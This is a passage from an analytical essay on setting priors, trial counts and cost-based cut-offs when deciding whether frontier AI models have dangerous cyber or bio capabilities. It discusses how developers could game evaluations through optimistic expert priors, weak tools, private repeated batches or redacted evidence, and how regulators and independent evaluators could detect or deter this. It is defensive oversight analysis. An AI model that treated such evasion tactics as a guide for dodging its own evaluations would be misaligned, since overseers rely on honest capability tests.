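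Scoring experts on their past predictions would discourage developers from choosing the same optimistic experts again. A proper scoring rule gives experts the best expected score when they state what they believe. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An expert who believes a model has a 20% chance of completing a task can expect a score of 0.160 by saying 20% and 0.183 by saying 5%.

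That difference is small compared with the effect of chance on any one outcome. The honest expert's average lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 114 independent predictions, and few experts have a record that long on dangerous capabilities. An expert could also answer honestly on routine questions and bias only the forecast that matters to the developer.

### A one-way rule

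Under a one-way rule, an informative prior can prevent a developer from clearing a model but can never be the reason for clearing it. The developer analyses the results with a fixed default prior and again with the informative one, and clears the model only if the exceedance probability is below 5% both times.

If the default prior is uniform, the developer needs at least 28 failures in a row. An optimistic informative prior can't reduce that number, so none of the convenient options in the first table help the developer. A pessimistic prior can increase it. Beta(2, 1), for example, raises it to 44.

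This asymmetry fits how evaluations work. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can show what a model is at least able to do but can't establish an upper limit. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A failure may therefore stop counting as evidence once someone improves the tools, while a success still counts. Taken literally, this argument goes further than the one-way rule, because even 28 failures wouldn't establish an upper limit.

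The rule only controls the prior, so a developer could change other parts of the test instead. It might run the model with weak tools, repeat batches in private or argue for a higher threshold. It might also ask for the Jeffreys prior as the default, which requires only 18 failures. Because the rule allows any amount of pessimism, an outside body could block a model by choosing a strong enough prior. The rule would also need a cap on pessimism.

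The main drawback is that a ten-trial test could never clear a model. Anthropic's exercise with five teams of biologists would need 28 teams, all unsuccessful, to clear one. Developers would often have to keep their safeguards on models that don't need them.

Critics could also object that the rule discards reassuring evidence. Suppose an older model failed all 300 trials, the developer lightly retrained it to improve its writing style, and the new version failed all ten of its own. Almost nobody would think the new version's success rate was likely to be above 10%, yet the rule would require 18 more trials. If this happened with every minor update, developers would spend scarce testing time on the models that least need it.

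A defender of the rule can reply that the developer may still present the old results as a separate argument. The EU's code of practice for AI developers allows this kind of argument for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, and must know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. Outsiders can check these conditions one by one, which is harder when a developer has condensed the same evidence into a prior worth 20 trials.

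This reply works well for near copies of older models. It is weaker when the evidence is good but the models differ noticeably, for instance if a new model has failed hundreds of easier versions of the task. The one-way rule then discards useful information to protect against a developer who would misuse it.

### Making the developer pay for its belief

The developer often knows more about its model than any outsider, so its honest prior would be valuable. A regulator can't rely on asking for it, because the developer gains by sounding confident, but it can learn something from what the developer is willing to pay.

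*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a company can pay $10 million for a trial that approves 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug doesn't work would gain only $5 million on average from its 5% chance of approval, so it wouldn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same chance is worth $50 million, and the company would run it. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be ineffective. If the trial approved only 0.5% of ineffective drugs, companies that knew their drugs didn't work would again not run it.

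*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023), by the same researchers, turns this into a bound. Suppose a trial costs C, approval is worth R, and the test approves a bad product with probability at most τ. A company that expects to at least break even must believe that its overall chance of approval is C/R or more. The chance that the product is bad and still wins approval is at most τ. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

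P(bad product, given approval) ≤ τR/C.

The regulator doesn't need a prior, because the company's decision to pay for trials reveals part of the company's prior. For US drugs, the paper assumes that the final trials cost $50 million. It finds that the usual requirement of two positive trials keeps the share of false approvals low for typical drugs, worth $1 billion to $10 billion, but doesn't ensure this for drugs worth $100 billion.

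Suppose that clearing a model is worth $100 million to its developer. A developer who knows that its model's success rate is 10% has a 35% chance of passing a ten-trial test, so it would gain on average from any test that costs less than $35 million. A 29-trial test would deter it at a cost of $4.7 million. If tests cost much less than these amounts, a developer's willingness to run them reveals almost nothing about its model, so a regulator would have to charge a large fee.

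No developer would pay a fee larger than clearance is worth, so R/C is at least 1. Raising the fee therefore cannot lower the bound below τ, which is 35% for the ten-trial test.

A regulator can learn more about a developer's prior by offering a choice of tests. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) proposes menus in which each option combines a test, a cost and a reward, so that a company's choice reveals its prior. In an invented example, a model's success rate can only be 2% or 20%, and clearance is again worth $100 million. The developer chooses one of two tests, and the model must have no successes in that test to be cleared.

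| Test | Fee | Chance of passing at a 2% rate | Chance of passing at a 20% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trials | $30 million | 82% | 11% |
| 29 trials | $5 million | 56% | 0.2% |

The short test is the better choice only for a developer that puts the probability of the 20% rate below about 7%. By paying the extra $25 million, the developer shows that it holds this belief. Ten failures in ten trials would then lower that probability to less than 1%, so an informative prior could justify clearing the model.

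Bates and colleagues also consider rewards that grow with the evidence, instead of a single yes-or-no decision. They prove that bad products are unprofitable on average if the reward is the cost multiplied by an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the product is bad. One e-value for the AI example is the likelihood ratio between a 2% and a 10% success rate. After ten failures this ratio is 2.3, so the developer could earn up to 2.3 times its fee, perhaps through a limited release. The ratio rises to about 12 after 29 failures and about 71 after 50. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that ordinary significance tests lack this protection because a company with a worthless product can still profit on average if the prize is large enough.

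Two 2026 papers study these designs. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* covers developers who must state their expected effect size before an experiment, and *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* covers adaptive experiments.

AI developers would be harder to regulate this way. Shi and colleagues assume that companies can decide whether to take part but can't alter the results, whereas AI developers often run their own tests and choose the tools. The payments also reveal only what a developer believes, which may be wrong. Bates and colleagues show that companies lose money as a group if they are wrong too often. This is less reassuring when there are only a few companies and one mistaken clearance could cause harm far greater than any fee.

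### Who could enforce these rules?

The EU's code of practice is the most detailed candidate. It offers developers one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, but following it is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI were due to start on August 2, 2026.

The part of the code on severe risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for scientifically rigorous evaluations. It lists "large enough sample sizes" and measuring statistical significance and power among the ways to show rigor. It sets no minimum number of trials and has no rule on priors.

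Some of its other requirements could support such a rule:

- Developers must describe and justify their criteria for acceptable risk in a framework, which they confirm at least two weeks before release. They could register a prior there, though by then testing may have started.
- They must add a safety margin that allows for weak capability elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been. An expert prior much narrower than past forecasting errors would be hard to reconcile with this.
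- They must give the EU's AI Office all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk. The office can also ask why they chose a particular method, so it could request the tipping point.
- They must use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or they can't find anyone qualified.

The public would see less than the AI Office does. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only if it's necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information, which might include the earlier results behind a prior. The code gives more protection to outside evaluators who study a model after its release, since a developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

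Independent evaluators with access inside a company could also check its priors. In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its risk assessments and that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

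These redactions can be extensive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and had the right to say whether they depended on redacted material. A similar arrangement for priors might let an evaluator report that a verdict depends on the prior without disclosing the prior.

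OpenAI gave outside evaluators access in November 2026. It had earlier joined Anthropic, Google and Meta in a METR pilot covering risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Companies can therefore allow fuller disclosure, but an evaluator that needs their consent for access would have difficulty imposing a rule they dislike.

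The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter point out that AISI, the UK government institute, has no regulation to enforce, so it can't make a developer use a one-way rule. But AISI designs and runs its own simulated attacks, so it could register a prior before each test, publish verdicts under a fixed set of alternative priors, and decline to call a model below a threshold after only ten failures.

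## Should an informative prior decide the outcome?

Even if an outside panel supplies an honest prior, the developer has to decide how much weight to give it and how sure to be before clearing a model. The examples so far have mostly used a conventional 5% cut-off, but a developer can also derive a cut-off from how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Setting the cut-off from costs

Let H be the cost of holding back a safe model, such as lost revenue and useful work that nobody gets to do with it. Let M be the cost of clearing a dangerous one. If the exceedance probability is q, clearing the model has an expected cost of qM, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − q)H. Clearing is cheaper when

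q < H/(H + M).

Kaur derives the same rule in terms of odds. The usual 5% cut-off is right if M is 19 times H, and a 1% cut-off is right if M is 99 times H. The table applies the rule to the hypothetical test with a 10% threshold.

| M/H | Cut-off | Straight failures needed, uniform prior | Straight failures needed, Beta(1, 19) | Smallest whole b that clears after ten failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
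| 9 | 10% | 21 | 3 | 12 |
| 19 | 5% | 28 | 10 | 19 |
| 99 | 1% | 43 | 25 | 34 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 65 | 47 | 56 |

With a 1% cut-off, ten failures no longer clear the model under Beta(1, 19), because the exceedance probability is 4.7%. The developer would need Beta(1, 34), which means being 97% sure before testing that the model was below the threshold.

Each tenfold increase in M raises the number of failures required by about 22. Using Beta(1, 19) instead of the uniform prior lowers that number by only 18, so a disagreement about M can matter more than one about the prior.

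The costs are hard to estimate. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models AI release as a game between attackers and defenders, treats the cost of delay as specific to each developer and release. Outsiders can't observe it directly, so the paper tries a range of values. Estimates of harm are also uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The same tenfold uncertainty about M would be equivalent to 22 trials. The developer bears much of H, but other people bear most of M, so a developer that counts only its own losses will choose too high a cut-off.

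The rule treats every model above the threshold as equally harmful, although a model that succeeds 60% of the time is presumably worse than one that succeeds 11% of the time. Anterola and colleagues instead estimate harm by multiplying the number of attacks by their chance of success and the harm each success does, so the estimate depends on the posterior mean. After ten failures, the mean is 8.3% under the uniform prior and 3.3% under Beta(1, 19), so the uniform prior gives 2.5 times as much expected harm. The prior still matters, but a small change in it changes the estimate slightly instead of reversing a decision.

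### Letting the prior count

The case for an informative prior is that ignoring what evaluators already know wastes evidence, and that a default prior is also a choice.

To check how much a developer gains, suppose M is 19 times H. A developer with a uniform prior never clears a model after 10 or 20 trials, while one with a Beta(1, 19) prior clears any model that fails every trial. The table gives each developer's average loss per model tested under different true distributions of success rates.

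| Trials | True distribution of success rates | Developer with uniform prior | Developer with Beta(1, 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(1, 19) | 0.86H | 0.83H |
| 10 | Beta(1, 9) | 0.61H | 1.42H |
| 20 | Beta(1, 19) | 0.86H | 0.54H |
| 20 | Beta(1, 9) | 0.61H | 0.59H |

In the first row, about 3.1% of models are above the threshold and still fail all ten trials. Clearing them adds a loss of 0.031 × 19H, or 0.59H per model tested. Another 24% are safe but succeed at least once, and holding them back adds another 0.24H.

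With ten trials, the informative prior barely reduces the average loss even if it is exactly right, because the exceedance probability of 4.7% is so close to the cut-off that clearing the model and holding it back have nearly the same expected loss. If the prior is moderately too optimistic, it more than doubles the average loss. With 20 trials, the same prior reduces the average loss by over a third if it is right and does not increase it if the true distribution is Beta(1, 9).

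This is a reason to use an informative prior when the exceedance probability is well below the cut-off, but not to rely on one when the probability is only just below it. A developer could require that a plausible error in the prior would not change the verdict. In this example, the 10-trial verdict fails that check and the 20-trial verdict passes.

### Reporting only the likelihood ratio

Evaluators could avoid choosing a prior by reporting only the likelihood ratio and letting whoever makes the decision supply the prior. This suits an outside evaluator whose report will go to a developer, a regulator and the public.

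A ratio for "above 10%" against "below 10%" depends on how the prior weights the rates on each side. Ten failures divide the odds that the model's success rate is above 10% by about 20 under the uniform prior, but by only about 3 under Beta(1, 19). This is because the uniform prior gives a lot of weight to rates such as 70%, which ten failures almost rule out, whereas the weight Beta(1, 19) gives to rates above 10% is mostly on rates close to 10%.

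If an evaluator published only the larger factor, a reader worried about a 12% success rate would think the test much more informative than it is. It would be safer to publish ratios for several pairs of rates, along with the number of successes and trials, so that readers can calculate any others they want.

Even basic counts are often missing. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about frontier models and found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

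For most AI models, the developer makes the decision, so leaving the prior to the decision-maker gives that choice to the party with the strongest interest in a convenient prior.

### Using the prior to plan the test

A developer could instead use its prior to decide how many trials to run, and then judge the results without the prior. Suppose the developer expects success rates to follow Beta(1, 19) and will use the exact test with its 5% error limit. It can use the prior to calculate the chance that the test will clear its model for each number of trials it might run.

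| Trials | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing the model, under Beta(1, 19) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cannot clear | 0% |
| 29 | 0 | 40% |
| 46 | 1 | 50% |
| 76 | 3 | 60% |

The developer can then decide whether going from 46 trials to 76 is worth the expense. An overly optimistic prior mainly hurts the developer. If success rates really follow Beta(1, 9), the 29-trial test would clear only 24% of models, but it would still have less than a 5% chance of clearing a model with a 10% success rate. Similarly, the Active Site planners' forecast made their trial less informative but didn't enter the main analysis.

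Priors can also affect when testing stops. AISI's optstop tool uses a hierarchical Bayesian model to measure precision, and a strong prior makes an estimate look precise sooner. If testers stopped once the 90% interval was less than 10 percentage points wide, and every trial failed, they would stop after nine trials under Beta(1, 19) and after 27 under the uniform prior. AISI recognises that stopping is most dangerous when successes are rare, so optstop requires more data if the estimated success rate falls below 1%. That safeguard wouldn't protect a test with a 10% threshold, because the estimate after nine failures under Beta(1, 19) is still above 3%.

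The main drawback of keeping the prior out of the verdict, as with the one-way rule, is that the developer can't use good evidence from outside the test to clear a model. But this approach gives experts something useful to do without requiring outsiders to trust them.

### Treating an unresolved capability as present

The most cautious approach is to treat a model as dangerous whenever the developer can't rule out the capability. OpenAI did this with Astra in August 2026. Based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests, the company concluded that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, while testing was still under way (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

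Before it was sure whether Astra met the Critical threshold, OpenAI paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements and restricted its access to networks and tools. On September 1, after more testing, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. Constantin reports that AISI later considered the Zero Energy results consistent with a Critical rating.

Waiting for certainty would have left the model under weaker controls for more than three weeks. But one correct precaution doesn't show how often this approach would restrict safe models. Astra's strong preliminary results also gave OpenAI reason to suspect the capability, so the case differs from one in which a model has failed every trial but the test was too short to clear it.

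Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to almost every model, because no finite run of failures completely rules out a 10% success rate. A developer would have to treat an old, weak chatbot as capable of dangerous hacking if it had been tested only ten times, even if it failed every trial. Nobody does this, because people already believe that the old chatbot is harmless. The approach therefore needs either a prior or a fixed number of failures that counts as ruling the capability out.

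The harm from being wrong also depends on what treating the capability as present involves. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. These harms count toward H, but they are much smaller than the harm from never releasing the model, which makes this kind of caution easier to justify.

### The beliefs behind overall judgements

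Developers' overall judgements may already depend on something like a prior. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy under which the chief executive and another senior official made the "ultimate determination" of whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. That is a judgement about probability, and a few failed trials can't support it without some prior belief about the model.

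An outsider can't work out that belief from the decision alone. Suppose a developer clears a model that failed all ten trials, and has no other evidence. The developer might have an optimistic prior, such as Beta(1, 19). Or it might have a uniform prior, which gives an exceedance probability of 31%, and think that clearing a dangerous model is less than 2.2 times as bad as holding back a safe one. In the first case, the developer may be wrong about the model. In the second, it weighs the two errors in a way that most of the public would probably reject.

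Stating the prior and the cost ratio separately would show which of the two explains the decision. Kaur's template for reporting tests includes both. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in a SaferAI report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. But they advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

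That caution is reasonable, because a senior official who weighs interviews, test transcripts and past experience may not have a definite distribution in mind, and asking for one could produce a number that only looks precise. A stated prior improves accountability mainly if the developer registers it before the test and outsiders can later compare it with what happened.

### Counting the same evidence twice

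An expert's prior may rest on the same benchmarks that a developer cites as separate evidence. In Murray and colleagues' study, for example, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help attackers, given certain scores on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Their estimates already account for those scores, so an analyst who adjusted for them again would count the benchmarks twice.

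Suppose a model's success rate is either 2% or 20%, and an expert considers these equally likely. The model then gets a low score on a public benchmark, which is four times as likely if its rate is 2%, so the expert lowers the probability of the higher rate to 20%. Ten failures in the main test lower it to 3.2%. But if the analyst starts from the expert's 20% and counts the benchmark a second time by multiplying the odds by a quarter, the probability after the ten failures is 0.8%. If the developer clears models when this probability is below 1%, it will clear this one only because the analyst counted the benchmark twice.

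An analyst can legitimately use a benchmark to form a prior and then update it with new trials, as long as they know what the expert has already seen. One approach is to ask for the expert's belief before showing the benchmark score, and then ask separately how likely that score would be for a dangerous model and for a safe one.

A subtler problem is that two tests can share a flaw. If testers use the same weak tools for the benchmark and the simulated attack, a capable model may fail both for the same reason. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios would then exaggerate the evidence that it is safe. Shared flaws can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the vulnerabilities in a public benchmark during training, so it built a new version with 20 disclosed more recently. If experts base their prior on the old scores, the new version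 can correct the developer's estimate but leave the mistake in the prior.

### Combining evidence in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network can represent these connections. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity, such as the quality of the tools, and arrows show which quantities affect others. Each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. When evidence changes one probability, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities for the rest of the network.

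Suppose again that the two possible success rates are 2% and 20%, with equal prior probabilities. The evaluator adds a node for the tools to the network and gives a 30% probability that they are so weak that even a dangerous model would succeed only 2% of the time in the test. After ten failures, the probability that the model is dangerous is 28%, compared with 12% if the evaluator had assumed that the tools worked. If a positive control later shows that they do work, the probability falls to 12%.

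In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using such networks to decide when cyber risk is intolerable. They argue that developers' thresholds rely too heavily on strict yes-or-no limits and vague words such as "meaningful". A network could combine benchmarks, red-teaming and expert opinion, and show which assumptions produced its answer. Each expert's opinion would count as a hypothetical number of observations, which is the same idea as an effective sample size.

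A network can prevent double counting if it includes each benchmark result once and has the right arrows, unless the experts who fill in the tables have already taken those results into account in their answers.

It also needs many more judgements than a single prior. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of the 32 combinations of causes. A test with ten trials can inform very few of these, so most would come from experts. Anterola and colleagues calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of its stages, so small errors also multiply. If an evaluator overestimates the probability of each of five stages by 20%, the result is about 2.5 times the correct value.

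Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data are scarce, that a network needs regular maintenance, and that there is no objective set of intolerable-risk cases to validate it against. They also point out that how much risk is intolerable is a question for society, not a statistical one. Anterola and colleagues tried a related expected-harm method on biological risks and concluded that the evidence was too limited to set a threshold.

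For now, networks are more useful for finding gaps in the evidence than for clearing models. In the example above, the network shows that checking the tools could lower the probability of danger by more than half, so checking them might be a better use of time than refining the prior for the model itself.

### When more trials are the better answer

Experts are unnecessary if the developer can cheaply run more trials. According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Using Beta(1, 19) instead of a uniform prior saves a developer 18 trials, which would cost about $3,000 at $168 each. A failed run could cost more, because the model may keep working until it reaches its limit, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of delaying a major model.

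The earlier comparison of costs leads to the same conclusion. If Beta(1, 19) is right and M is 19 times H, going from 10 trials to 20 lowers the average cost from 0.83H to 0.54H. If H is $1 million, the ten extra trials save an average of about $290,000 and cost about $1,700 in model usage.

But more runs on one network provide little evidence about others, and a trial on a new network costs far more than $168. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy. An informative prior about how much success rates vary between networks may therefore be more useful than one about a model's success rate on a single network.

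METR reports that the Active Site human trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and needed a team of four for more than a year. Most of the cost was fixed, so testing another AI model with participants already recruited would add relatively little. METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and suggests that AI companies could pool funds for such trials.

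At those prices, an informative prior could be worth the cost of an expert panel. But the Active Site forecasts show how wrong such a panel might be, so the panel's prior would be better used to plan the next trial than to replace it.

### Release schedules and reversible decisions

Time may be a tighter limit than money. According to METR, AI companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial. An eight-week trial with novices can't fit that schedule, but simulated attacks can, because testers can run many at once. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from November 10 to 13, shortly before the model's release.

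METR proposes running human trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year, and using them to check whether the quicker tests are reliable. Developers would keep releasing models between trials. This is tolerable only if developers can tighten a model's safeguards when a trial reveals a problem, and if misuse is unlikely to do severe harm in the meantime.

Being able to reverse a deployment lowers M, which raises the cut-off. Suppose M is 99 times H, but the developer can restrict the model quickly enough to prevent 90% of the harm. M falls to 9.9 times H, and the cut-off rises from 1% to 9.2%. Under the uniform prior, the developer then needs 22 straight failures instead of 43. With Beta(1, 19), ten failures are again enough to clear the model. This reduction in harm depends on the developer noticing misuse in time, and changing the model's safeguards can't contain a virus that someone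 has already released.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Anterola and colleagues point out that users can copy such a model and remove its safeguards, and their method allows its expected harm to be higher than that of a model offered only through the developer's service. If publishing the weights triples M to 297 times H, the developer needs 54 straight failures under the uniform prior.

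Limited release can reduce H. OpenAI first gave Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, so it could sell the model while keeping tighter control of its most dangerous uses. If the loss from keeping safeguards on a safe model is only a tenth of the loss from delaying it, H falls by a factor of ten. With M unchanged, the cut-off for removing the safeguards falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the uniform prior requires 65 failures instead of 43. The developer can run those trials after release, with the safeguards still in place.
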